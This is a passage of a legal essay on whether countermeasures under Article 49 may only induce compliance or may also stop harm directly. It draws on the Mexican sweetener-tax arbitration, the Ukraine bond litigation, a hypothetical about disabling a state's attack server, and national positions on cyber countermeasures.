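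The judgment therefore leaves open whether an injured state can induce compliance by doing the other state's part, and whether a countermeasure must aim only to induce compliance or can also aim to protect the injured state. The tribunals that later ruled on Mexico's sweetener tax and Ukraine's unpaid bond did examine purpose.

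## Mexico's sweetener tax and Ukraine's unpaid bond

Ten years after the Danube judgment, an arbitral tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between states and foreign investors, had to decide what a supposed countermeasure was for. In *Archer Daniels Midland Company v. The United Mexican States* (2007), Mexico claimed that it had taxed certain soft drinks to press the United States into keeping its trade promises. Two American companies said the tax was meant to protect Mexican sugar producers.

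### The sugar dispute

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994, required the United States to admit some Mexican sugar duty-free. The amount depended on Mexico's surplus, the sugar it produced beyond what it consumed. Shortly before the treaty took effect, the two governments exchanged letters on whether to include the sweetener high-fructose corn syrup when calculating this surplus. The English and Spanish letters differed, and Mexico later maintained that they had produced no agreement.

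For the 2000 trade year, the United States admitted 116,000 tons of Mexican sugar duty-free, while Mexico put its surplus at about 500,000 tons. Mexico asked for an arbitration panel on the disagreement in August 2000, but the two states had still not set one up at the end of 2001. Mexico accused the United States of blocking the appointment of panelists.

Meanwhile, corn syrup was replacing sugar within Mexico. The companies estimated that it rose from none of the soft drink industry's sweetener in 1991 to a quarter in 1997. On 31 December 2001 the Mexican Congress passed a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks and syrups that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar, and on the services used to distribute them. The tax lasted from January 2002 until the end of 2006.

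Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle Ingredients Americas, which jointly owned a Mexican syrup maker, claimed that the tax breached NAFTA's protections for investors. Mexico replied that even if it did, the tax was a lawful countermeasure against the United States. James Crawford, the Commission's former special rapporteur, appeared for Mexico at the hearing.

The tribunal accepted Article 49 and the International Court's conditions as customary law. An analysis of countermeasures would normally begin with whether the United States had broken NAFTA, but the tribunal had no power to decide that. It could only examine the remaining conditions, all of which Mexico had to meet, so it started with the purpose of the tax.

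### The evidence of purpose

The tribunal first considered the events leading up to the tax. For more than four years, Mexico had charged anti-dumping duties (extra charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices) on American corn syrup. In August 2001 a NAFTA panel found these duties unlawful, and in November the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted a ruling against them. Mexico's Congress passed the tax about six weeks later. The president of the companies' Mexican business testified that he first heard of a possible tax in October, and that members of Congress had told him they wanted to protect the sugar industry.

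The tribunal concluded that the tax arose from the dispute over anti-dumping duties, not the one over sugar exports. The timing alone is ambiguous, because the export dispute was also unresolved in December 2001, but the other evidence mostly supported that conclusion. The text of the tax law did not present it as a response to the United States. The tribunal found one brief reference to the sugar dispute in the legislative record and none to countermeasures. The representative who introduced the proposal said that legislators were "committed to protecting the domestic sugar industry".

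Other Mexican authorities had described the tax in the same way. When President Fox suspended it in March 2002, the Mexican Supreme Court annulled the suspension, partly because it defeated the legislature's aim of protecting the sugar industry. A WTO panel later found that the protection was intentional. The economy minister had said that the law violated NAFTA's section on investment, but he could have said the same of a genuine countermeasure. Apart from the passing remark in the legislature, however, the tribunal found no Mexican statement from the time that presented the tax as a response to American conduct.

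The tribunal accepted that Mexico might have wanted both to protect its sugar industry and to influence the United States. But it expected a defence based on inducement, "even coupled with protection", to be supported by substantial evidence of that aim from the time of enactment, and Mexico had almost none. It therefore found that Mexico had not proved the purpose that Article 49 requires. It stressed that this was a finding of fact about Mexico's intent, not a ruling on the law.

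### Intent, design and effect

The test was thus what Mexico intended when it enacted the tax. The tribunal also used the word "motive", but it inferred Mexico's intention mainly from the law's design and from public statements by officials and courts. It did not try to establish what individual legislators privately hoped for.

The tribunal gave less weight to the tax's likely effect. In discussing proportionality, it added that the tax was not an appropriate means of securing American compliance, and that Mexico could have used measures that left investors' protections intact, though it did not name any. The finding on the tax's effect is less convincing than the one on intent, because a tax that hurts American-owned companies could well lead them to lobby Washington for a settlement.

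In July 2006 the two governments settled. They agreed on duty-free quantities of Mexican sugar and American syrup, and Mexico promised to repeal the tax. A successful countermeasure might end in a bargain like this, but it is unclear how much the United States gained from Mexico's promise, because Mexico had lost its WTO appeal in March and had to repeal the tax anyway. The tribunal mentioned the settlement among the facts of the case but did not rely on it when deciding what the tax was for.

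Any government with competent lawyers can satisfy a test based on public statements by writing in a law's preamble that it intends to induce compliance, but doing so also commits the government. It identifies the breach and tells the other state how to get the measure lifted, and it undermines its own defence if it keeps the measure in place after the other state complies. Mexico's law did not identify a breach or set out how the tax could be lifted, so an American official reading it in January 2002 would have had no reason to think that admitting more sugar would end the tax.

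Timing can also disprove a claimed purpose, as the International Court of Justice showed in *Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia v. Greece* (2011). Greece had opposed its neighbour's admission to NATO in 2008, despite a 1995 agreement that restricted such objections. Greece argued in the alternative that its opposition was a countermeasure. The Court found only one breach by the neighbour, the use of a prohibited symbol, which had stopped in 2004. It was therefore not persuaded that Greece had objected in 2008 in order to end that use. The Court could rely on the dates without searching legislative debates for Greece's intention, as the tribunal in the Mexican case had done for Mexico's.

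### Protection as compensation

Mexico also described the tax as a "compensatory measure". Mexico needed domestic buyers for the sugar it could not sell in the United States, and the tax gave Mexican bottlers a reason to buy it. In a separate ICSID case, another syrup maker, Corn Products International, claimed that its customers had switched to cane sugar immediately. The tax may therefore have made up for part of the loss that Mexico blamed on the United States, at the expense of American-owned companies.

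Mexico compared this with a remedy in NAFTA itself. Under Article 2019, a state that had won before an arbitration panel could suspend trade benefits "of equivalent effect" if the two sides failed to settle within 30 days. This let the injured state restore a rough balance, but only until the two sides reached agreement. Mexico had never obtained the panel report that the remedy required.

The tribunal treated the benefit to Mexican producers as a different purpose from inducing compliance, though the two could coexist. It did not decide whether a state may use a countermeasure to offset its own loss. On this approach, relief for the injured state does not make a measure unlawful, but the state has to prove separately that it wanted to change the other state's conduct. According to ICSID (2008), the tribunal ordered Mexico to pay $33,510,091 for the companies' lost profits, plus interest.

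### Ukraine's refusal to pay

Ukraine's dispute with Russia raises the question of compensation more directly, since a state that refuses to pay a debt already holds money it could treat as reparation. In December 2013 Ukraine issued $3 billion of bonds, and Russia bought all of them. In the High Court's judgment, *The Law Debenture Trust v Ukraine*, Blair (2017) recounts Ukraine's claim that Russia had pressed it to take the loan instead of signing an association agreement with the European Union. The bonds carried 5 per cent interest and fell due in December 2015. English law governed them, and an English company, Law Debenture, acted as trustee for their holders.

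Russia invaded Crimea early in 2014. Ukraine kept paying interest, about $233 million in three instalments, but its government suspended payment days before the principal fell due. Parliament extended the suspension indefinitely in April 2016. By then the trustee, acting on Russia's instructions, had sued Ukraine in London for $3.075 billion.

Ukraine's main defences were that it had lacked the legal capacity to borrow, that Russia had obtained its consent by duress, and that implied terms of the contract barred Russia from demanding repayment. It also argued that, even if it owed the money, international law entitled it to withhold payment as a countermeasure. Fountain Court Chambers (2017), whose barristers represented Ukraine, described these countermeasures as a response to the invasion of Crimea.

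Ukraine, like State B with its unpaid loan instalment, could have withheld the $3 billion to press Russia to leave Crimea or pay for the damage, or to keep the money as compensation. Ukraine alleged that Russia had done billions of dollars of damage to its infrastructure and seized assets worth billions more. If so, Russia probably owed Ukraine more than Ukraine owed Russia, and Ukraine had an obvious reason to keep the money whether or not this influenced Russia.

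The evidence of Ukraine's purpose is mixed. Its government called the measure a moratorium and spoke of suspending payment, which suggests that payment might resume. The finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, explained that parliament had made the suspension indefinite "in order to preserve Ukraine's rights". That could mean keeping the money as leverage or as security for compensation, but in this explanation he did not identify anything Russia could do to be paid. In its duress defence, Ukraine also claimed that by adopting the moratorium it had set the contract aside altogether. Litigants may plead inconsistent defences in the alternative, but Ukraine's claim to have cancelled the debt gives little sign that it intended to pay later.

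The contract distinguished between withholding money and collecting compensation. Ukraine had promised not to use any right of set-off, which would have let it deduct what Russia owed it from what it owed on the bonds. In the Court of Appeal's *Ukraine and The Law Debenture Trust Corporation PLC*, Ukraine's lawyers accepted that this clause prevented it from using a separate debt or claim for damages as a defence to payment. Set-off would have extinguished the debt up to the amount deducted, whereas a debt left unpaid remained due and kept accruing interest.

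### What the English courts decided

The trustee applied for summary judgment, which allows a court to decide a claim without a trial if the defence has no real prospect of success. It argued that an English court could not rule on countermeasures and should treat the case as an ordinary debt claim. Blair rejected the countermeasures defence along with the others, granted the application and ordered Ukraine to pay. In 2018 the Court of Appeal agreed with him about countermeasures but held that Ukraine's duress defence needed a trial.

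In the final appeal, *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), all five UK Supreme Court judges sent the case to trial, according to a summary of the judgment. Four of them limited the trial to duress arising from Russia's alleged threats of force and struck out the countermeasures defence.

The majority gave two reasons. English law has no defence corresponding to a state's right to take countermeasures, and disputes between states about international law are inherently unsuitable for national courts to decide. The majority left open whether public policy might sometimes justify an exception to the second, because it considered the first sufficient on its own.

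Both reasons concern what an English court may decide. The majority did not hold that Ukraine had the wrong purpose, or that international law forbade it to withhold the money. An international tribunal could still find the refusal to pay lawful as between Ukraine and Russia, but on the majority's reasoning that finding would not give Ukraine a defence to the trustee's claim in London.

Lord Carnwath, dissenting on this point, was the only judge at the UK Supreme Court to endorse the defence under international law. He thought Ukraine met the conditions for a countermeasure, and would have allowed the defence to go to trial in what he called a "wholly exceptional case". His opinion supports the view that a state can withhold a debt as a countermeasure even when it has suffered large losses of its own. But it is weak authority on the question of purpose, because no one had tested what Ukraine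 intended in December 2015. The trustee had largely accepted that the courts should assume Ukraine's version of the facts when deciding the trustee's application.

The form of Russia's loan also makes it hard to treat Ukraine's refusal to pay as a countermeasure. Article 49 concerns international obligations that the injured state owes to the responsible state, but Ukraine had promised under an English contract to pay an English trustee. Russia could also have sold the bonds, and if a pension fund had bought them, Ukraine's refusal to pay would have hurt the fund's members instead of Russia. Neither problem would arise if one government lent to another by treaty and could not sell the debt.

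Neither Mexico nor Ukraine stopped the breach it complained of. Mexico's tax helped its producers sell sugar at home but did not itself get more of their sugar into the United States. Ukraine kept $3 billion, but Russia remained in control of Crimea. An injured state would welcome such relief whether or not it hoped to change the other state's conduct, so the relief is weak evidence of whether the measure had the purpose that Article 49 requires.

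A measure that directly ends the breach is more closely connected with the responsible state's obligations, because it achieves what that state should have achieved by stopping the breach. The tribunal in the Mexican case could not have dismissed such a measure as unconnected with the breach. But under that tribunal's approach to evidence, the injured state would still have to show that, when it acted, it wanted compliance from the other state as well as an end to the harm.

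## Disabling a server that another state is using for an attack

The hypothetical that Lahmann built on the Brno hospital attack is a good test of what each reading of Article 49 allows.

Suppose again that an agency of State A unlawfully attacks a hospital in State B through a command server in A. B can prove this, and none of its possible replies would amount to force. The server sends instructions to malicious software in the hospital's network, and the attack would end if the server went offline. The agency has also copied 40,000 patients' records onto the server.

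### Three replies

B's cyber agency proposes three operations. B could disable the command server. It could leave the server running but delete the patients' records from it. Or it could disable the unrelated email server of A's trade ministry and tell A that it will restore the ministry's email when the attack stops. Each operation means breaking into a government computer in A, so we can assume that each would breach the same duty to respect A's sovereignty.

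In *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, Deeks gives an example much like the third operation. She imagines that Russian military intelligence put malware into the voter rolls of twenty North Carolina counties and prevented 20,000 people from voting. She suggests that the United States could temporarily disable a server that carries the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications. This would not remove the malware and could work only by persuading Russia to stop. Deeks therefore adds that the United States would have to make clear what it was responding to, perhaps in a speech beforehand or a message soon afterwards. Countermeasures must respect the inviolability of diplomatic archives and documents, and a foreign ministry's server may well hold some, so a trade ministry's email would be a safer target.

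The two readings treat the three operations as follows, provided that B meets the other conditions for a countermeasure.

| B's reply | Inducement reading | Direct-action reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the command server | Lawful if B uses the loss of the server to press A to call off the attack | Lawful because it ends the attack |
| Delete the patients' records | Hard to justify, because A cannot recover the records by complying | Arguably lawful as a form of restitution |
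| Disable the trade ministry's email | Lawful as pressure | Lawful as pressure |

Deletion fits the inducement reading worst, because once the records are gone, B has nothing left to offer A in return for compliance. B could threaten to delete something else, but then the pressure on A would come from the threat rather than from the deletion already carried out. On the direct-action reading, B can reasonably argue that A owes restitution and that erasing the copies is the closest B can get to restoring the situation before the theft.

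Permanent deletion also cannot be reversed, but this may not rule it out as a countermeasure. Article 49 requires only that the injured state be able, as far as possible, to resume performing its own obligations, and B can go back to respecting A's computers. *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2014) makes a similar point about a countermeasure that blocks a website by flooding it with traffic. The injured state can restore the service later, even though users may have permanently lost the chance to do what they wanted that day. It would also be absurd to require B to keep a copy of the stolen records so that it could later return them to the state that stole them.

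### The command server and the trade ministry

The inducement reading seems to give a perverse result. B acts unlawfully if it shuts down the command server just to save its patients, but lawfully if it shuts down the trade ministry's email, even though that leaves the hospital under attack and keeps uninvolved officials from doing their jobs. Yet shutting down the server seems easier to justify under the rule on proportionality, since Schmitt thinks a countermeasure is less likely to be disproportionate when it is of the same kind as the breach.

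One answer is that countermeasures often affect people who did nothing wrong. When the United States prepared to keep Air France out of Los Angeles, the passengers were not to blame for the dispute over Pan American's flights. This explains why B may target the ministry, but not why the command server should be off limits. Respect for A's territory doesn't explain it either, because B would break into a computer in A in both cases.

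A better answer is that the inducement reading allows B to disable the command server, as long as B does so to press A into calling off the attack. Protecting the hospital at the same time does not weaken B's case. The tribunal in the dispute over Mexico's sweetener tax was willing to accept inducement "even coupled with protection", if the state could prove it. Tsagourias (2015), in *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations*, quotes the jurist Karl Zemanek's similar view that no countermeasure "fulfils in reality only one function".

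B must still be able to claim credibly that disabling the server presses A to stop its attack. If A's agency can rent another server within the hour, losing the first one gives A almost no reason to stop. The pressure is greater if the server held tools that took months to build, or if B announces that it will disable every replacement until the attack ends. Schmitt accepts that a state may combine measures that would not be enough individually to make the other state desist, but he says that states may not use countermeasures for deterrence. B may therefore keep disabling servers until A abandons this attack, but may not disable them to deter attacks that A has not yet begun.

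Whether B hides its responsibility for disabling the server helps show whether it is trying to stop the harm directly or press A to comply. If A's technicians conclude that the command server failed because of a faulty disk, the hospital is just as safe, but A is under no pressure to change its policy. A secret attack on the trade ministry's email would be pointless, because A would not know what it had to do to get the email back. So if B is content for A never to learn why its server failed, B is probably not trying to induce A to do anything. Keeping only the method secret does not suggest this, because B can admit that it disabled the server without explaining how it got in.

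The perverse result is therefore less common than it first appears, because B can usually make a protective shutdown fit the inducement reading by adding a demand and a promise to restore access. The difficulty is greater if A cannot comply. Suppose the malicious software spreads on its own and A's agency can no longer recall it, but B could stop it by altering a file on the command server. A still has a duty to B to stop the attack, but pressure cannot make it do so. Dias argues that a countermeasure that cannot achieve its aim is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. On the inducement reading, B then has no countermeasure that could stop the attack, although it could still press A for compensation.

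Tsagourias avoids this result by basing the legality of countermeasures partly on the wrongdoer's "inability or unwillingness" to put matters right. Pressing a state to do what it cannot do makes no sense, so his reference to inability is easiest to understand if the injured state may sometimes put matters right itself.

The command server is also not always the less harmful target. A's agency may rent it from a private company. Dias and Schmitt both accept that a countermeasure may affect private equipment if the measure is directed at the responsible state, which is using the equipment for the attack. But Lahmann warns that a server used in an attack may also perform critical functions in the country where it is located. If the command server is also used to dispatch ambulances, disabling it could do much more harm than cutting off trade officials' email.

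### Demand, notice and urgency

Article 52(1) requires B to demand that A stop the attack and repair the damage, to notify A of any decision to take countermeasures, and to offer to negotiate.

According to Dias, Crawford derived the demand from the purpose of countermeasures. A state may not realise that it is in breach, and without a demand it may have no chance to stop before the injured state acts. In the hospital case, A's ministers may not know what their agency is doing, and a telephone call could be enough to end the attack.

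This shows that the responsible state should have a choice before the injured state acts, but not that it must still have one afterwards. A creditor may have to demand payment before court officers can seize a debtor's goods, but the officers who then seize them are not persuading the debtor to pay. The demand in Article 52 could work in the same way. A would have the chance to stop the attack, and B could stop it if A refused.

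Some scholars have doubted whether a state must make a demand before taking a direct measure, and Dias cites writers as early as Hans Kelsen in 1932. There would be little point in discussing the procedure for direct measures if they were always unlawful. But Kelsen was writing when reprisals still included forms of self-help that the law has since abandoned, and "direct" has not always had the same meaning. Dias reports that Arangio-Ruiz found states taking "direct" countermeasures in urgent cases without a prior demand, but her example is freezing assets, which still lets the target state decide whether to comply.

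Article 52(2) allows an injured state to take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" without first giving notice or offering to negotiate, for example while a hospital is under attack. The injured state must still demand that the responsible state comply, though some governments claim that urgency removes this requirement in cyberspace. Dias thinks the requirement is easy to meet because the demand has no set form or timetable, an earlier public condemnation of the same conduct may suffice, and in an urgent case the injured state could act immediately after making it. On this view, B could send A's foreign ministry a two-line message and disable the server a minute later.

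The phrase "preserve its rights" is wide enough to include shutting down the server, because B has a right not to have its hospital attacked and the shutdown preserves that right. This seems to help the direct-action reading, but the usual examples do not show that the phrase's drafters had stopping an attack in mind. In these examples, the injured state acts quickly to keep its means of pressure. Deeks notes that the Commission's commentary mentions freezing a state's assets before it can withdraw them. Schmitt imagines a state responding to serious cyber operations against its banks by blocking the responsible state's electronic access to its own bank accounts. Advance notice would let the responsible state move the money.

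The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of international law in cyberspace by experts working with support from a NATO-accredited centre, relaxes the rule further. According to Deeks, the experts thought notice was unnecessary if it would make the countermeasure meaningless. This exception could easily cover the command server, since an hour's warning would give A's agency time to move its operation. It could also cover the trade ministry's email, because A could arrange a backup. The exception therefore helps a state act effectively under either reading.

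### When B must restore the server

Under Article 53, the injured state must end its countermeasures "as soon as the responsible State has complied with its obligations". In the simple case of the trade ministry, B restores the email once A has called off the attack and paid for the damage.

The command server is a harder case, because disabling it ends the attack without any compliance by A. If the end of the attack counted as compliance, B would have to restore the server as soon as the attack stopped, and the attack would begin again. The direct-action reading cannot sensibly require this, so B must be able to keep the server offline until A itself does something, such as ordering its agency to abandon the operation. Even on this reading, then, A's decision determines how long the measure lasts.

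Article 52(3) raises a similar problem. An injured state must suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act "has ceased" and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions. Dias explains that such a court may be able to order provisional measures, which do the same job as countermeasures. Suppose B has disabled the server and the two states have gone to court. On a literal reading, the attack "has ceased", so B should restore the server that A wants to use for the attack. The provision makes more sense if it is read as covering cases where the responsible state stopped the act itself. A court order against resuming the attack would reduce the danger, but B would be unwise to restore the server before obtaining one.

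These rules thus assume that the responsible state can end a countermeasure by complying. They do not require the injured state to keep suffering the harm until then. B can protect the hospital at once and still leave A a way to recover its server. The rules are much harder to apply to a measure that leaves A nothing further to do, such as deleting all the records to fully satisfy A's duty to make restitution. B could not end that measure when A complied, because it would already be complete.

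### After the attack has ended

Now suppose A's agency stops the attack after three days, before B has done anything. The hospital has spent 2 million euros on repairs, A refuses to pay, and the stolen records are still on the server.

Because A still owes reparation, B may disable the trade ministry's email or the command server to press A for the 2 million euros. The direct-action reading gives B no additional power over the server at this stage, because the attack has ended and disabling the server would not repair the hospital.

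If A owes restitution for the stolen records, the direct-action reading might let B delete them, whereas on the inducement reading B would have to press A to delete them. Neither course is reliable, because B can delete only the copies it finds and may be unable to check whether A has kept a promise to delete the records.

B may also fear another attack. Schmitt allows countermeasures during a pause if the breach is one of a series and the injured state can reasonably conclude that more will follow. Dias also thinks that several cyber operations can form a single continuing breach, depending on whether the same state carries them out and how closely they are connected in time and cause. She cites the commentary to Rule 21 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. If A's agency has attacked the hospital every weekend for a month, B may therefore take countermeasures during the week, before the next attack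 begins.

However, B may not disable the server before the first attack, even if it sees A's agency preparing the attack. Schmitt says that countermeasures have no equivalent of anticipatory self-defence, and Deeks reports that the Tallinn experts took the same view because countermeasures aim to make a state stop a breach. A rule designed mainly to protect victims might have allowed earlier action. But this limit is not a reason to reject direct measures, because any remedy for a breach, direct or indirect, has to wait until there is a breach.

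### What cyber lawyers mean by compliance

Most of these writers say the purpose of countermeasures is to induce the responsible state to comply, but few ask whether this rules out a measure that simply ends the harm.

Schmitt's account can be read either way. He writes that the "sole permissible purpose" of countermeasures is to return a situation to lawfulness, and stopping the attack on the hospital makes the situation at least more lawful. But he also defines countermeasures as acts meant to "compel or convince" the responsible state to desist. He also discusses a 1998 hack-back by the US military against activists who were flooding the Pentagon's website with traffic. In his view, its lawfulness as a countermeasure would depend on whether the activists had breached international law and how they were connected to a state. He does not say there whether the operation had to influence that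 state, although his general conditions, including the one on purpose, would still apply.

Deeks's essay has a similar gap. It concerns an American strategy to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", which describes direct action. She concludes that the United States may justify such operations as countermeasures if, among other things, it intends them to prompt the other state to stop. But in the example she works through in detail, the operation involving the Foreign Ministry server does not halt the malicious activity at its source. She never explains how an operation that does halt it would prompt the other state to do anything.

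The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* provides less support for direct measures than its focus on cyber operations might suggest. According to Deeks, its experts inferred the ban on anticipatory countermeasures from the aim of getting a state to cease its wrongful acts. Dias cites the opening of the commentary to Rule 21 only to show that a state is now able to stop a breach remotely, which does not settle whether the law permits it to do so.

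Dias also lists Lahmann's 2020 book, *Unilateral Remedies to Cyber Operations*, among works arguing that states should apply the conditions for countermeasures more flexibly in cyberspace. Relaxing the conditions on notice or timing would not necessarily widen the purposes that countermeasures may serve. In his essay on the hospital, Lahmann doubts that hack-back is workable under current law, mainly because a state can rarely prove in time who is attacking it. He does not suggest that stopping an attack is the wrong purpose for a countermeasure.

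Tsagourias goes furthest towards accepting that countermeasures may stop harm directly. He accepts that Article 49 defines them as a means of inducing a state to comply, but thinks that they have always served other purposes too. He adopts Enzo Cannizzaro's classification, in which countermeasures may restore the legal balance between the parties, impose a burden on the wrongdoer, coerce it into complying, or secure for the injured state the benefit that it should have received. Cannizzaro calls this last function "executive", and a state can achieve it without the wrongdoer's cooperation.

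Disabling the command server is clearly an executive measure. Tsagourias would judge its proportionality by its function, which presumably means asking whether B did more than it needed to free the hospital. This test is sensible for a direct measure, and easier to apply than comparing a hospital's injuries with a ministry's lost email.

Cannizzaro's four functions are less convincing as proof that Article 49 permits executive measures than as a description of what countermeasures do in practice. They also include retribution against the wrongdoer, and the Commission plainly rejected punishment as a purpose. If using countermeasures for a function were enough to make that function lawful, punishment would be lawful too.

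Dias, citing work by Federica Paddeu, puts the question more precisely than the others. She asks whether the purpose of countermeasures is limited to "inducing or procuring compliance by the responsible state", or whether the injured state may carry out that state's duties itself. Put this way, the dispute is about who performs the duty, and both inducing and "procuring" compliance leave that to the responsible state.

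Her practical argument, that direct action may be the only way to stop a breach, is better than her argument about the word "induce". She suggests that disabling the computers behind the ransomware attacks on Costa Rica could have been a countermeasure if a state had been responsible for the attacks. A small country attacked by a large one may not have enough influence through trade or debt to change that government's mind, but with some technical skill it may be able to disable a server. A rule that permits only pressure therefore favours states with large economies, as several developing countries feared when the Commission was drafting the Articles. Direct measures favour states with advanced cyber agencies, but they might at least give some smaller states an effective reply.

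### The case for excluding direct measures

An opponent of all direct measures could cite the Air Services award. In a passage that Schmitt quotes, the tribunal wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". When B disables the trade ministry's email, it is betting that A will reconsider. A may also offer a settlement or reply that B has misunderstood the law. If B disables the command server and asks for nothing, it relies instead on A's inability to keep B out.

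This matters because countermeasures are self-judging at the outset, meaning that B can decide A has broken the law and act before any court agrees. The opponent would argue that if countermeasures may only apply pressure, the accused state keeps some control over the outcome, because it can hold out, negotiate or propose arbitration. A direct measure lets the accuser impose its preferred result before anyone else has considered the dispute.

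That objection is serious for permanent measures but less persuasive against a temporary shutdown, because pressure also harms A before anyone has ruled on the dispute. A's trade ministry loses its email on B's judgment alone, just as A's cyber agency would lose its server. If B is wrong, it is responsible for either operation. Pressure may even be more dangerous, because how much B needs depends on how stubborn A is. Schmitt warns that cyber countermeasures could lead to rapid exchanges of retaliation. If B stops the attack at its source, it need not act more harshly each time A refuses to give in, although A might still retaliate for the intrusion.

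The opponent can also point out that self-defence and necessity already let states stop harm directly, but only under strict conditions. If a state could treat every direct measure against a breach as a countermeasure, it would rarely need to meet those conditions. It could, for example, enter another state's computers to stop even a minor breach of a trade treaty.

There is good reason, however, for necessity to be harder to invoke than countermeasures. It can excuse harm to a state that has done nothing wrong, whereas a countermeasure is available only against a state that has already breached its obligations, and A has a weak claim to keep using a server to attack a hospital. Proportionality also limits the response to minor breaches, but it was not designed to determine how far a state may go to stop a harm. Schmitt contrasts it with self-defence, in which a state may use the force it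 needs to defeat an attack. A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, even if only something stronger would make the other state stop.

The proportionality test for countermeasures is not based on what is needed to stop the harm, as the test for self-defence is. One might expect it to be if countermeasures were meant to let states stop harm themselves. But the test is not based on what is needed to persuade the other state either, although the United States and Japan wanted it to be. Dias reports that Ireland and, it seems, the Tallinn experts shared their view, but she rejects it because it could justify excessive measures. The Commission likewise treated proportionality as partly independent of whether a measure was necessary to secure compliance. The test limits both measures that stop harm directly and measures that press a state to comply, but it was not designed specifically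 for either.

The case for excluding direct measures is therefore strongest when B permanently deletes data or secretly shuts down a server and asks nothing of A. It is weak when B openly disables the command server, tells A how to recover it and restores it once A has complied. Anyone who rejects even that would have to explain why B may put the same pressure on A through the trade ministry's email while the attack on the hospital continues.

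## What governments have said and done about stopping cyber operations at their source

If enough governments accept that countermeasures may stop harm directly, customary law may allow it, whatever the drafters of Article 49 intended. Customary law depends partly on what states believe the law permits, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Operations against foreign servers are mostly secret, so the best evidence of that belief is the papers and speeches in which governments explain how international law applies in cyberspace.

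*Government of Republic of Korea Announces its Position* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 32 countries that had issued such papers by June 2025, plus the European Union and the African Union. That is about a sixth of the UN's 193 members, although the two unions represent many more. Most of the papers survey the law broadly and cover countermeasures in a few paragraphs, and some began as voluntary contributions to a 2021 United Nations compendium.

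### The wording of the positions

The *Countermeasures* entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work, collects the written positions of more than twenty states. The table sorts some of these positions, along with those of the two unions, by how each describes the purpose of a countermeasure. The United Kingdom appears twice because its officials have used both kinds of wording.

| Group | State or body | Purpose of countermeasures | Example of a permitted measure |
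|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement only | United Kingdom, 2018 and 2021 | "inducing" the other state to comply | None that stops an attack |
| Inducement only | Germany, March 2021 | "in order to induce that State to comply" | Reconnaissance to prepare a countermeasure |
| Inducement only | United States, 2021 | "designed to induce" a return to compliance | None |
| Inducement only | Canada, April 2022 | "only to induce compliance" | None |
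| Inducement only | Costa Rica, July 2023 | "only in order to induce" cessation or reparation | None |
| Inducement only | European Union, November 2024 | "in order to induce" compliance | None |
| Includes ending the operation | Netherlands, July 2019 | Not stated | Shutting down systems used for an attack |
| Includes ending the operation | France, September 2019 | To protect French interests and induce compliance; "to end the initial violation" | None |
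| Includes ending the operation | Australia, 2020 | "to secure cessation of, or reparation for" the conduct | None |
| Includes ending the operation | Norway, 2021 | "to induce a State to cease" or resume compliance | Disrupting the attacker's capability |
| Includes ending the operation | Switzerland, May 2021 | "aimed at prompting" cessation or reparation | Blocking the foreign computer used in the incident |
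| Includes ending the operation | United Kingdom, May 2022 | "to stop the offending behaviour and ensure reparation" | None |
| Includes ending the operation | Denmark, July 2023 | "to procure the cessation" and achieve reparation | None |
| Objection or reservation | China, October 2017 | Urged states not to bring countermeasures into cyberspace | None |
| Objection or reservation | Brazil, 2021 | Questioned whether the rules are customary law | None |
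| Objection or reservation | African Union, January 2024 | Reserved its position on their legality | None |

### Three governments that gave examples

The Dutch government gives the plainest example. Its *International law in cyberspace* illustrates countermeasures with a hypothetical operation "to shut down networks or systems that another state is using for a cyberattack". State B would be carrying out such an operation if it disabled the command server in State A. The document is the appendix to a letter that the foreign minister sent to parliament on 5 July 2019, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*.

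The Dutch government then listed strict conditions. The injured state must attribute the attack and invoke the other state's responsibility, it must normally give notice, and the measure must be temporary and proportionate. The list does not require that the measure aim to induce the other state to comply. This omission supports the view that countermeasures may stop harm directly, but perhaps not by much. The passage is a summary for members of parliament that refers them to a 2011 letter for a fuller account, and lawyers often leave conditions they accept out of a summary.

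The Netherlands later joined the other EU member governments in approving a text that does mention inducement. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), approved on 18 November 2024, says an injured state may take countermeasures "in order to induce" the responsible state to comply. The declaration leaves national positions intact, so the Dutch example still stands. Dutch officials most likely think that shutting down an attacker's systems can be a way of inducing it to stop, and so see no conflict between the declaration and their own position. This supports B if B disables the server openly and tells A how to get it back, but helps B less if B asks nothing of A.

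Norway wrote that states may take countermeasures "only" to induce another state to stop a wrongful act or resume compliance, but in the same document it gave the example of disrupting an aggressor's capability to conduct an operation such as election interference. Norway added that the disruption would otherwise violate the aggressor's sovereignty, so it was relying on the law of countermeasures to justify the operation. However, the example appears in a passage about when a state may act without warning, and Norway did not explain how disrupting the capability would influence the other government.

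Switzerland came closest to an explanation. In its view, a countermeasure must impose a legal disadvantage aimed at prompting the responsible state to stop or to make reparation. A measure with this aim need not target the computer behind the incident. The Swiss government therefore concluded that blocking that computer may be lawful, and that breaking into other computers may be too. Under this test, B must be trying to get A to stop, whether it acts against the command server or the trade ministry's email. Of the three examples, the Swiss one fits the inducement reading best, because it treats a shutdown at the source as one form of pressure among several.

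### Governments that only used broader words

France is the only government in the table that named protection as an aim separate from inducing compliance. Its defence ministry wrote that countermeasures are designed to protect French interests and to induce the responsible state to comply. The word "and" suggests that a measure should do both, which would be close to the mixed purpose that the tribunal in the Mexican tax case was willing to accept. The ministry then wrote that the "sole purpose" is to end the initial violation. Read literally, this would rule out using countermeasures to obtain compensation after an attack has ended, although Article 49 allows that use.

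The English text of the French paper is also unreliable in its details. One sentence requires the attacking state to "comply with its obligations" as a condition of countermeasures, but the ministry presumably meant that the victim must first ask it to comply. The text's choice of verbs is therefore a poor basis for a theory of countermeasures.

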